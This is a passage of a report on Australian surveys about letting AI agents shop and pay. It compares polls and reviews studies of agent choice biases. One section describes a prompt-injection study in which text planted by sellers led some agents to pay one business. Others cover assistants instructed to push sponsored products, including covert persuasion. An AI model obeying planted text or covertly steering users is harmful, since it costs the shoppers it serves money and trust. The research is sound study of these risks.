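Cognizant's survey gives little support to the idea that Australians are about to let AI pay for them. On a scale of 0 to 100, Australians' comfort with AI scored 48 for learning about products, 30 for buying them and 40 for using them afterwards. Cognizant expects resistance to automated buying to fade from 2030 as trust grows, citing how people got used to e-commerce and mobile phones. This forecast repeats the payments industry's argument, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

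### What a lower price can do

Lower prices could also change people's minds. Four days before Commerce published its survey, AdNews' *The AI brief Australians are handing brands* (2026) reported that 63% of 1,005 Australians surveyed by the media agency Atomic 212° would accept an AI-only service if it cost less. The figure was 80% among those aged 18 to 34 and 51% among those 55 and over. Most respondents would consider switching for a saving of 10% to 20%.

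Commerce also found that 63% of its respondents were interested in an AI shopping agent, but the matching figure is a coincidence. Atomic 212° asked about services in retail, banking and insurance, cars, utilities and travel. An AI-only service might be an insurer whose customers deal with a chatbot instead of staff, and people could accept that without being willing to let AI spend their money.

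Still, the survey suggests that saving money could win over some reluctant shoppers. A saving of 10% to 20% on an $80 microscope is $8 to $16, which might persuade a parent to try an agent when a safer payment system alone would not. The survey also gives some support to the payments industry's view, since 40% wanted access to a human if something went wrong. But 84% expected to know when they were dealing with an AI, and a payment token doesn't provide that information.

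### Safeguards and who sells them

The companies making this argument earn money from payments. Visa's revenue in its latest financial year was nearly $46 billion on 281 billion transactions, or about 16 cents each. Visa might earn the same from the microscope whether the parent or an agent pays by card, but it gains if agents lead people to buy more and loses if agents use a rival payment method. IT Brief Australia noted that Visa's approach would put the company at the centre of these purchases. PYMNTS Intelligence isn't disinterested either, since Visa has commissioned research from it.

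The safeguards can still be useful. A card network whose agents kept buying the wrong things would lose customers, so it has good reason to make the protections work. But it also has a reason to describe people's doubts as a payments problem, because it can sell a solution to that.

PYMNTS Intelligence lists approval before a purchase among the features that build trust, but a parent who checks the microscope and presses "confirm" is still deciding what to buy. If approved purchases become popular, the result would therefore support the adviser view as well as the payments industry's argument. Unsupervised purchases would be a better test, because they should stay rare if the adviser view is right and spread if the payments industry is right.

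In Cognizant's survey across four countries, comfort with automatic reordering fell from 28% for a $25 item to 22% at $100 and 18% at $500. Like the spending limits that Ipsos recorded, this suggests that shoppers fear losing money, which better protection could ease. Yet even people who were happy for AI to choose their brand of coffee wanted to click "buy" themselves. A wrong bag of coffee costs very little, so fear of a large loss can't be the whole explanation.

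Australian merchants seem to expect customers to accept AI help up to the point of unsupervised payment. In Mastercard's research, 73% believed their customers were comfortable with AI filling a cart and starting checkout, but only 42% believed the same of autonomous payments. These are merchants' guesses. The 73% looks optimistic beside the 4% of shoppers who wanted AI help at checkout, and research by Visa suggests that the 42% may be optimistic too. According to FinWave Japan, only 20% to 30% of people in Australia, Singapore and Japan trusted AI to buy everyday household goods, although 67% to 90% used generative AI.

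Easy refunds would probably do more than payment tokens to reassure shoppers who fear getting the wrong product. Card networks can reverse some disputed payments, but shops largely set their own rules for returning a working product that doesn't suit the buyer, so the payments industry would need shops' help to offer easy refunds.

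## The view that shoppers are right to be cautious

Some researchers think shoppers have good reason to hesitate, because an AI agent can choose badly and may serve the interests of the company that runs it more than the shopper's. Payment companies treat this reluctance as a problem to solve. If the researchers are right, shoppers would be sensible to keep AI away from checkout until the agents improve, no matter how safe payments become.

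### Woolworths' Olive

In January 2026, the supermarket chain Woolworths said it would build Google's AI into its chatbot, Olive, later in the year. Until then, Olive had mostly answered questions and pointed shoppers to information. The new version would plan meals, read handwritten recipes, apply loyalty discounts and, with the customer's permission, add groceries to their online basket.

Woolworths said Olive wouldn't complete purchases, so customers would still approve and pay for every order. Google's system can also handle checkout, according to Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Woolworths claims a first as it inks deal with Google*, so Woolworths seems to have chosen this limit. iTnews' *Woolworths gives agentic-powered Olive chatbot to its 200,000 staff* (2026) reported that the company has since given the new Olive to its 200,000-plus staff, with "eight judges" to safeguard its responses.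 But an answer that passes an accuracy check can still favour the brand Woolworths most wants to sell.

In the University of Sydney's *Do Woolworths shoppers want Google AI adding items to buy?* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, argued that the customer's final approval matters less than it seems. Someone who asks Olive, Woolworths' AI assistant, for a meal plan could get a full basket based on past purchases, current promotions and local stock. The customer then reviews Olive's selection, but by checkout Olive has already shaped most of what the household will eat. Gal expects this to change people's habits and spending over time.

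He also argued that Olive's suggestions would reflect Woolworths' promotions and commercial relationships. People can recognise an advertisement and ignore it, but they can't easily notice a cheaper pasta sauce that Olive never suggested. Household data concerned him even more. A year of meal plans can reveal a family's illnesses, religion and money troubles. Google has said it doesn't train its models on this data, but Gal thought it was unclear how long the companies would keep it or what else they would do with the insights. Customers usually consent once to profiling that goes on for years.

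Woolworths' chief executive, Amanda Bardwell, described the same features as a service. She said in iTnews' *Woolworths to incorporate agentic AI into its Olive chatbot* that Olive would spot "the specials that matter to your budget" and save customers time. Both accounts could be right, since a special can save a family money and also be stock Woolworths wants to clear.

Gal wrote before customers could use the new Olive, so he had no evidence of how it affected what they bought. There is some indirect evidence from the hardware chain Bunnings, which used the same Google product to build an assistant called Buddy. Google Cloud reports that Buddy doubled online conversions (visits that end in a purchase) and significantly raised the average order value. Some customers may have bought screws they would otherwise have forgotten, and others may have bought things they didn't need, but the sales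 figures don't distinguish between these purchases.

If Gal is right, shoppers who keep AI away from checkout are being cautious at the wrong stage, because someone who lets Olive fill the basket and then pays without its help is still exposed to nearly everything he describes.

### What sways an AI buyer

Gal worried about whom an agent serves, but even an agent with no commercial loyalties has to choose well. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do, using a mock online shop. Each page showed eight Amazon listings in two rows of four. The listings covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers asked an AI agent to choose whatever would suit a typical person.

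For each category, they created 500 versions of the page by shuffling the products, changing their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly adding labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because the labels were random, any effect they had on the agent came from the labels themselves rather than from product quality.

The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to a product's score, U. In their model, the chance that the agent picks product *j* is

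P(*j*) = exp(U*ⱼ*) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)]

With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would become odds of 2.9 to 9, or about 24%. The table shows how other changes affected the same 10% chance.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
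| "Sponsored" label added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Much of the agents' behaviour was sensible. They preferred cheaper and better-rated products, were less likely to choose advertised ones, and reacted to price about as strongly as human shoppers do. But they gave far too much weight to "Overall Pick", a meaningless label. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller whose product had the label could charge 92% more without losing sales.

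A product's position on the page also strongly affected the agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose products towards the right. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped, but telling them to put price first made them more careful about price and weakened the effect of "Overall Pick".

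Sellers can also exploit an agent's habits without lying. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description and instructed it not to invent features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points.

These results describe models from 2025, and newer models were already making fewer mistakes than older ones. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical products, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 missed slightly cheaper products about 9% of the time. The latest models in the study almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand. A parent who wants a microscope for under $80 that works without a computer is therefore better off saying so than asking for a good microscope. But updates don't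 always remove a bias. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent switched from favouring the bottom row to the top one.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) also varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a simulated shop, and called agents "strongly biased choosers".

More recently, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this influence in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They matched pairs of products, either two headphones or two coffee makers, on price, rating and specifications, then added one sentence to one product's listing. They raised that product's price until the AI recommended it only half the time. The price increase measures what the sentence is worth to a seller.

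GPT-4o would accept a price about 13% higher, or $17 more on a $130 pair, for headphones described as a best-selling model chosen by over 10,000 customers. For headphones described as number one, with over 100,000 customers, it would accept a price 21% higher. Popularity is some evidence of quality, so paying a little more for a popular product isn't foolish. But GPT-4o would also accept a price 22% higher when a listing said that nine in ten buyers keep the product than when it said that one in ten returns it, which is harder to defend because the two statements give the same fact.

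Most of the models in this test were old by the time the study appeared in October 2026. The exception was Jev, a 2026 model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The keep-or-return wording didn't affect Jev's choices, and an expert recommendation offset only 1.5%, against nearly 20% for GPT-4o. The number-one claim still offset 15%. This is progress on some weaknesses, but Jev is a different kind of model, so its results don't show how much the usual chatbots have improved. Buecheler and colleagues used only six pairs of products in each category, so the ranking of the claims is more reliable than the exact percentages.

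### Sellers with agents of their own

Sellers can have AI agents too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft researchers and a colleague at Arizona State University, describes a simulated market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, messaged their agents, received offers and paid.

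The researchers scored each purchase as

customer's benefit = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. The value was twice the average price of the items. If the dish cost $11 on average, buying it for $10 at the right restaurant gave the customer a gain of $12, which is the $22 value minus the price. Buying it for $10 at a restaurant without the required live music was a loss of $10.

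When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Shoppers hope to hand over the work of comparing a hundred options, but as the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better.

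Every model also accepted the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time. Restaurants in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better or charging less. Agents that always wait for several offers would remove much of this advantage, so the fault may be one of the easier ones to fix.

Text on a web page can also mislead an agent. A language model receives both its user's request and the page's contents as text, so it may mistake a sentence planted by a seller for an instruction. For example, an agent might obey a product description that orders it to buy the product, which a person would dismiss.

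In a simulation, Bansal and colleagues planted such instructions in the descriptions of some businesses. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to a business with planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts but failed against some of the strongest. Better models therefore seem to help. Earlier research cited by Buecheler and colleagues found that specially written pages could also make search assistants already in public use promote one seller's products and disparage competitors'. As more sellers tried it, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often.

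### When the assistant is paid to persuade

The company that runs an assistant writes its instructions, so the company doesn't need to trick it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it.

Customers can defend themselves against this surprisingly easily. *Just Ask for a Table* tested what a user could say to get around the sponsorship. The most effective request, which was for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. It probably works because the table puts the cheaper flight beside the sponsored one. The request only helps people who know to make it, and it can't reveal options that the assistant never looked up.

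Recommendations matter only if people follow them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

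| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the higher ranking on the search page had little effect. Persuasion had a large effect, which the warning and labels didn't reduce by a statistically significant amount. That is discouraging for the many British shoppers who told Commerce that clear labelling mattered to them. Fewer than a quarter of the participants exposed to undisclosed persuasion said they had noticed any bias.

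These people made the final choice themselves, but that didn't protect them. The result therefore counts against relying on an AI for advice at least as much as against letting it pay.

It is less clear that the persuasion harmed participants. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were as good as the others on average. The researchers also offered each participant $1 in place of the book, and those who had met a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep their book as everyone else. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) also notes that this comparison found no significant decline. About 5 percentage points fewer of those participants wanted the book after learning about the sponsorship. A real sponsor may pay to promote something overpriced, which would do more harm.

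The ads AI companies have announced so far are milder than this. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI has been testing ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users of its free and cheaper plans, and Google and Microsoft run ads in their AI search products. Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear in its product listings, and Anthropic says it will keep Claude free of ads and of advertisers' influence. An ad below an answer is more like the search page in the experiment than the persuasive chatbot. But outsiders who can't see a company's instructions to its model would struggle to tell if that changed.

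### Whether people choose any better

One objection to this caution is that people are poor shoppers too. They click on whatever comes first, miss the box that adds a warranty, and send money to fake shops. An imperfect agent is still worth using if it does better than the shopper would.

Two studies compare how people and AI agents respond to deceptive page designs, such as pre-ticked extras, confusing questions and fake claims of popularity. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added these designs to 55 live websites and gave the same kinds of shopping task to 29 people and five AI agents. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested 200 people and six agents, using 600 tasks on purpose-built pages and 100 on saved copies of real pages.

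| Test | People caught | Agents caught |
|---|---|---|
| *SusBench*, traps added to live sites | 33% | 32–38% |
| *DECEPTICON*, purpose-built pages | 31% | 60–79% |
| *DECEPTICON*, copies of real pages | 33% | 55–71% |

People did about equally well in both studies, but the agents matched them in one and did far worse in the other. This may be partly because Cuvin's team tested each purpose-built trap on an AI agent and used the result to make the trap harder, though that can't explain the gap on the copies of real pages.

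The kind of trap probably matters too. Fake popularity claims caught agents at least 60% of the time in *DECEPTICON* but less than 8% of the time in *SusBench*. In the example Guo's team give, the claim urged shoppers to start a free trial, which had nothing to do with the task. An agent told to buy the best air fryer has more reason to consider popularity, and the headphone experiment also found that bestseller claims work well on AI.

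The live-site test is better evidence about everyday shopping, but its human sample was small and young, with a median age of 25. Its results on pre-selected options are the most relevant to checkout. People avoided these options 44% of the time, while the agents avoided them between 13% and 37% of the time, but the human sample is too small to rely on that difference. A shopper who takes over at checkout because an agent might miss a pre-ticked warranty has a fair chance of missing it too.

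Better models alone may not solve this. In *DECEPTICON*, the largest version of one open model fell for 74% of the traps and the smallest for 39%, though the smallest also completed far fewer tasks and may often have failed before reaching the trap. Having a second AI watch for tricks reduced the traps' success rate by 28.6% on average. All these purchases took place in tests, which can't show how often agents buy unwanted things for real customers.

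There is also a theoretical case for letting an agent choose. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models shoppers who give too much weight to whatever stands out when they compare products. Suppose an assistant correctly shortlists the two best microscopes for a family. If the price difference stands out, the parent may buy the cheaper one even though the better one is worth the extra money to them. An agent that picks the microscope itself, and asks only for approval, avoids this mistake. But sellers may respond by raising prices, so shoppers don't always gain.

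The model assumes that the AI knows exactly what each person wants and always picks the best product for them, but an agent that pays almost double for a meaningless label falls far short of that.

An agent that made no more mistakes than a person could still do more damage, because many customers would share its mistakes. When people and AI agents did the same shopping tasks in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 45% of the agents' selections were duplicates, compared with 23% of the people's. In Allouah's mock shop, some brands of stapler never sold. A seller who finds a sentence that sways a popular agent could use it on everyone who shops with that agent.

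## What the 4% measures, compared with other Australian surveys

The adviser view, the payments industry's view and the case for caution all treat the 4% as a sign of reluctance but disagree about its cause. Other Australian surveys make it very unlikely that the remaining 96% all refuse AI help at checkout. YouGov polled Australians for the payments company Adyen in the same two months, and Adyen (2026) reported that 26% were comfortable with AI completing a purchase for them. In 2025, Visa reported that 62% were willing to hand over checkout tasks.

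Most of the spread probably comes from pollsters asking different questions of different people, since opinion is unlikely to swing that widely from one poll to the next.

### Seven surveys side by side

Companies with a stake in payments sponsored five of the seven surveys in the table. Three are Adyen's, Visa's, and the one by Commerce and PayPal. Cyber Daily's *Australians using AI to guide purchasing, finds Zip* (2026) covers another, by the buy-now-pay-later company Zip, and IT Brief Australia's *One in three Australians open to AI shopping assistants* (2025) covers one by the payments company Worldpay. The consulting firm EY published its own study, *From adoption to autonomy* (2026). Laguilles's *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (2026) reports the most recent poll, by Conjointly, a Sydney market research firm.

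| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Base of the figure | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce and PayPal, reported by AdNews | March–April 2026 | 1,000 | Adults who had bought online in the past month | Want AI assistance at checkout | 4% |
| Conjointly, reported by Laguilles | October 2026 | 1,442 | Adults | Would let an AI agent make a purchase without approval | 7% |
| Adyen | March–April 2026 | 2,012 | Adults | Comfortable with AI completing a purchase | 26% comfortable, including 5% fully; 64% uncomfortable |
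| Zip, reported by Cyber Daily | Published July 2026 | 1,323 | Zip's own customers | Comfortable with AI completing a purchase autonomously | 37% |
| Worldpay, reported by IT Brief Australia | Published December 2025 | 2,000 | Consumers in each age group | Comfortable letting AI shop for them | 52% aged 18–34, 40% aged 35–54, 12% aged 55 and over |
| EY | March 2026 | 1,019 | Adults | Would use AI, as an assistant or autonomously, to shop online for household items | 51%; the other 49% would not |
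| Visa | 2025 | 1,600 | The 90% who do this stage online, among cardholders aged 18–65 who shop online monthly | Would hand cart and checkout tasks to an AI agent | 62% |

No two of these surveys asked the same question, so their figures can't show a trend. The difference between 62% in 2025 and 7% in October 2026 is not evidence that trust collapsed.

Adyen's survey is the best guide to how many Australians object to AI completing a purchase. It asked adults in general about this directly, and it ran at the same time as the Commerce survey. About two-thirds were uncomfortable with the idea, a clear majority but well below 96%.

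### Wanting help and tolerating it

According to AdNews, 4% of shoppers "desired" AI assistance at checkout. Adyen, Worldpay and Zip asked whether people were comfortable with AI doing some of their shopping, which is easier to agree to. A parent who has chosen a microscope might be comfortable letting an AI place the order without wanting that help, since ordering takes a few seconds. That parent could truthfully say yes in Adyen's survey without reporting a desire for AI help in Commerce's.

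Shoppers can be comfortable with AI making a purchase unsupervised and still prefer to decide for themselves. Among Zip's customers, 37% were comfortable with AI completing a purchase autonomously, but 88% wanted full control over the final choice. These figures add up to 125%, so if they describe the same group of people, at least 25% gave both answers.

EY's study has a similar gap. When EY offered a choice between autonomous AI, an AI assistant and no AI, 49% of Australians chose no AI for buying household items online. Yet only somewhat more than a quarter of respondents in Australia and New Zealand were uncomfortable with an assistant that shops on a person's behalf, although this goes further than many kinds of AI help.

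The safeguards EY listed may explain some of the difference. EY presented the lower figure together with protections that people considered essential. Among Australians, 40% wanted a guarantee that they would not be charged without notice, 38% wanted easy ways to review, pause or turn off the assistant, and 37% wanted clear accountability if it went wrong. If mentioning safeguards made people more willing, that supports the payments industry's view. But the two questions also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from EY's figures how much the safeguards mattered.

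Conjointly measured tolerance by asking what people would allow, and only 7% would allow a purchase. The difference between wanting and tolerating therefore can't explain all the results in the table.

### Purchases with and without approval

Conjointly's question ruled out any final check by the shopper. Under that condition, half of respondents would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks. Only 25% would let it add items to a shopping list, 17% book a restaurant and 8% book flights or holidays. Money clearly matters, since fewer people would allow a purchase than an addition to a shopping list. But three-quarters did not agree even to the list, so the 7% also reflects a general dislike of software that acts without asking.

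Adyen's wording was more ambiguous, because an AI that "completes a purchase" might or might not ask for confirmation first. 26% were comfortable with the idea, but only 5% were fully comfortable with AI buying independently.

EY did not list the share of Australians who would let AI make purchases unsupervised, but its other figures put it at roughly 7% to 16%. Online shopping was not among the five tasks for which Australians were most willing to use autonomous AI. The fifth of those got 16%, so online shopping got at most that. It was also not among the top five tasks for an AI assistant, the fifth of which got 44%, so at most 44% would use an assistant for it. Since 51% would use one or the other for online shopping, support for autonomous shopping must be at least 7%, give or take a point for rounding.

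The three surveys of adults in general therefore produced similar figures for unsupervised purchases, at 5%, 7% and somewhere between 7% and 16%. The 4% is close to this range, possibly because many of Logica's respondents took "AI assistance at checkout" to mean an AI that pays without asking. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because a question about the stage at which people most want help could produce 4% for a different reason.

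Visa's 62%, at the other end of the table, covers much more than payment. Its checkout stage includes adding items to the cart, entering an address and applying discount codes, and a shopper could hand over all of these and still press the final button. According to Visa's note on its method, the 62% is for the most common online action at this stage, but no single checkout step in its Australian results got more than 48%. The figure may therefore count everyone who would hand over at least one step.

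Support was much lower for the payment step. Visa asked 401 Australians about buying a birthday gift, and 57% included entering payment details among the steps they would take online. Of those, 47% would let an agent do it, or about 27% of the 401. Most of Visa's Australian step-by-step figures for other products are identical to its American ones, which suggests a copying error, but the birthday gift figures differ. In the full sample, 24% would share a debit card number with the company offering the agent, and 20% a credit card number. These payment results are close to Adyen's 26%, although Visa's headline figure is much higher.

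None of the seven surveys had a clear result on approved purchases. The closest evidence is from Worldpay's survey, in which respondents named conditions that would make them more comfortable with AI shopping. IT Brief Australia reported that 44% wanted to review purchases before approval and 47% wanted to be able to cancel within 24 hours.

### Choosing one stage or rating every stage

Commerce has not said whether Logica's respondents chose one stage of shopping or ticked every stage at which they wanted help. This could greatly affect the result. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 shoppers, 300 of whom would accept AI help at checkout, all 300 could tick checkout if several answers were allowed. If only one were allowed, those who wanted help more at another stage would choose that stage instead.

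| Stage | Would accept AI help (tick as many as apply) | Most want AI help (choose one) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 650 | 330 |
| Comparison | 700 | 560 |
| Checkout | 300 | 40 |
| After the sale | 400 | 70 |

If a pollster lets these shoppers tick every stage where they would like help, 30% choose checkout. If they can choose only one stage, 4% choose checkout, because the other 260 people who would accept help there want it more at another stage. In both cases, 700 people would turn down help at checkout, but someone reading a headline based on the second question could easily think the number was 960.

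The example shows that a 4% result is possible when 30% would accept help, but it is not evidence that this happened in Logica's survey.

In Visa's survey, people considered each stage separately. Among Australians who did each stage online, 74% would hand over discovery tasks, 70% evaluation and 62% checkout, which put checkout only 12 points behind discovery. Zip's customers also considered the tasks separately, but 92% were happy for AI to compare options and 37% were comfortable with it buying autonomously, a gap of 55 points. Rating each stage separately therefore doesn't always produce a high figure for checkout, especially when the question makes clear that the AI acts alone.

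Question format had the same effect on the surveys' results about trust. Commerce and PayPal reported that 38% of Australians trusted payment providers most to deliver shopping agents safely. Visa let people name every company whose agent they would be comfortable using, and 48% named PayPal, 37% Amazon, 37% Mastercard, 36% Visa and 35% Apple. All five were named by more than a third of respondents, which at most two companies could have achieved if each person had been limited to one answer. Only 20% of Visa's respondents named their own bank, fewer than the 29% who named OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

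### Who answered

In Worldpay's survey, people aged 18 to 34 were more than four times as likely as those 55 and over to be comfortable letting AI shop for them. Conjointly found a similar gap, with 38% of people under 30 saying they would consider using a personal AI agent, compared with 12% of those over 55.

A survey's result can therefore change with the ages of its respondents, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose one sample is 40% young, 40% middle-aged and 20% older, and another is 25%, 30% and 45%. Using Worldpay's figures for each age group, 39% of the first sample would be comfortable, compared with 30% of the second. These samples are hypothetical, but Visa's survey did exclude everyone over 65, while Adyen's and Conjointly's had no upper age limit.

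Zip surveyed its own customers, who had already chosen a fairly new way to pay. They may be more open than other Australians to trying another, which might help explain why 37% of them accepted autonomous purchases when so few people did in the general surveys.

The wording of the question is a more likely reason for the low 4% than differences between the samples. Logica surveyed recent online shoppers, who are probably more open to AI shopping than adults in general, so its sample should have produced a figure above Adyen's 26%.

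The choice of sample may also affect whether Australians look unusually wary. Conjointly asked the same questions in the United States and found that 26% of Australians would consider a personal AI agent, compared with 32% of Americans. Visa found the opposite after showing people its video, with 57% of Australians expecting to use an AI shopping agent at least a few times a month, compared with 47% of Americans. Visa surveyed only people who already shopped online every month, so both results could be right for the groups they covered.

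### Visa's introductory video

Before answering questions about the agent, Visa's respondents watched a video of AI-assisted shopping that covered a birthday gift, groceries, travel and electronics. This helped ensure that they were all judging roughly the same thing. Many people have never used a shopping agent, and without a demonstration one person may imagine a chatbot that suggests gifts while another imagines an agent that can buy things with their credit card.

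The demonstration probably also made the agent look good, since a payments company has little reason to show its agent making a bad purchase. People who have just watched a purchase go smoothly may well be more likely to approve of the idea than people who have to imagine it.

Two of Visa's other results may indicate the size of the video's effect. When asked whether they would prefer to shop more or less with businesses that offer an AI assistant, 23% of Australians said more. When asked about retailers they had not recently bought from, 44% said an AI agent on the site would make them more likely to buy. The order of the results suggests that people answered the first question before the video and the second after it. The second figure was 21 points higher than the first in each of Australia, the United States and New Zealand. But the two questions are different, and Visa had no comparison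 group that skipped the video, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference the video caused.

According to Ionescu (2026), Worldpay gave respondents a description of an AI shopping agent before asking how comfortable they would be with one. Like a film, a description helps people answer the same question, but it may be less persuasive.

After watching the video, 17% of Australian respondents expected never to use the agent, and 22% would not share any of the listed kinds of personal data with the company offering it.

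### How precise the 4% is

In a survey of 1,000 people, 4% is 40 people. If Logica had picked its respondents at random from all recent online shoppers, the usual formula would give the sampling error, where *p* is the share who gave the answer and *n* is the number of respondents:

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] = 1.96 × √[0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000] ≈ 0.012

The margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points in either direction, so the true figure would probably be between 2.8% and 5.2%. The multiplier of 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if Logica repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure.

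The same formula gives 1.9 points for Adyen's 26% and 1.3 points for Conjointly's 7%. Random variation in who answered therefore can't explain the gap between 4% and 26%, and is unlikely to explain the gap between 4% and 7%.

The formula doesn't account for other errors. Even if Logica picked its respondents at random, as Tarre reported, it may have picked them from an online panel, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than other shoppers, or keener on bargains. A polling firm can adjust its sample to match the population's ages and locations, but this doesn't remove the bias if panel members think differently from other people of the same age in the same city. A larger sample from the same panel would have the same bias.

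Careless answers are a particular problem for small percentages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of the 1,000 respondents clicked at random on a list of four shopping stages. About ten would choose checkout, making up a quarter of the 4% who chose it. Ten stray answers would hardly change the 63% who were interested in trying a shopping agent.

Logica found that 57% of Australians used AI in their daily lives, while other surveys found higher rates of use. Visa found that 80% had used an AI chatbot in the past three months, EY that 77% had used some form of AI in the past six months, and Zip that 81% of its customers had used an AI tool in the past three months. Logica's sample may have been less keen on AI, but the gap may also be due to the different questions. Using AI "in daily life" suggests a habit, while asking ChatGPT one question is enough to count as use in the past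 three months.

### How many Australians already shop with AI

The survey results differ almost as much on how many people have already used AI to shop. In March and April 2026, Logica found that 20% of Australian online shoppers used AI tools when shopping, while YouGov found that 64% of Australians had used AI assistants to help browse, compare or discover products.

Other sources give figures between these two and above them. The Australian Marketing Institute's *Paypal Australia and YouGov report* (2025) covers an earlier poll. Duke's *Online shopping hits fresh record as consumers tap into AI tools* reports a 2026 survey by the online advertising body IAB Australia and the research firm Pureprofile. The highest figure comes from a survey by the payments company Stripe and the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reported in Stripe's *Consumer adoption is outpacing business readiness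 for agentic commerce*.

| Source | Who answered | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 1,000 recent online shoppers | Use AI tools when shopping | 20% |
| Cyber Daily | 1,323 Zip customers | Used AI to help with shopping decisions in the past three months | 36% |
| Australian Marketing Institute | 1,044 Australians aged 18–75 | Have used AI assistants for product searches while shopping online | 48% |
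| Adyen | 2,012 adults | Have used AI assistants to browse, compare or discover products | 64% |
| Duke | Online shoppers | Use AI tools when shopping | 30% often, 31% sometimes, 16% rarely |
| Stripe | More than 1,500 consumers in Australia and New Zealand | Already use AI for shopping | 81% |

PayPal sponsored both the poll that produced 48% in August 2025 and the survey that produced 20% the following autumn. The difference is much more likely to come from people who had tried AI once or twice, and said yes to the first question and no to the second, than from a real fall in use. A fall that large would mean that more than half of the Australians who shopped with AI had stopped within eight months.

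Visa's results support this explanation, because the share of its respondents who "use AI for shopping" can be 21% or 52%, depending on how often someone must use it to count. Visa found that 59% of its respondents were familiar with AI shopping assistants, and that 36% of those used them often or always. This is 21% of the whole sample, almost the same as Logica's 20%. Only 12% of the people familiar with the assistants never used them, so about 52% of the sample had used one at least occasionally.

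People may also disagree about what counts as AI. In the survey that Duke reported, 78% of shoppers used AI summaries before clicking through to complete a purchase. Someone who reads the summary at the top of search results may think of that as using AI or just as searching.

People should find it easier to say whether they have used a chatbot to compare products than to answer questions about an unfamiliar technology. If differences in wording and sampling can produce a 44-point gap on past use, they could easily produce the 22-point gap between the 4% who wanted AI help at checkout and the 26% who were comfortable with AI completing a purchase.

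### A test of the wording

Comparing surveys can suggest why their results differ but can't prove it, since the question, the sample and the date all change at once. A split-sample test would change only the question. A polling firm would recruit one sample of, say, 2,000 online shoppers and divide them at random into four groups of 500, each of which would answer a different question:

- At which one stage of shopping would you most like help from AI?
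- At which stages would you like help from AI? Tick all that apply.
- Would you be comfortable with an AI that fills in an order and waits for you to confirm it?
- Would you be comfortable with an AI that places and pays for an order without asking you first?

Because each person is assigned a question at random, a large difference between the groups would have to come from the questions. With 500 people in each group, a result of 4% would have a sampling error of about 1.7 points and a result of 30% about 4 points, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

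Suppose that 4% of the first group chose checkout and 30% of the second group ticked it when they could choose as many stages as they liked. Most of the 96% could then be shoppers who wanted help more at another stage, or who had no strong wish for it at checkout. If only about 4% of the second group ticked checkout, demand for help there would be very low however the pollster asked. The questions about comfort would then show how many of the remaining shoppers would object to an AI that waits for confirmation and how many would object only to one that doesn't.

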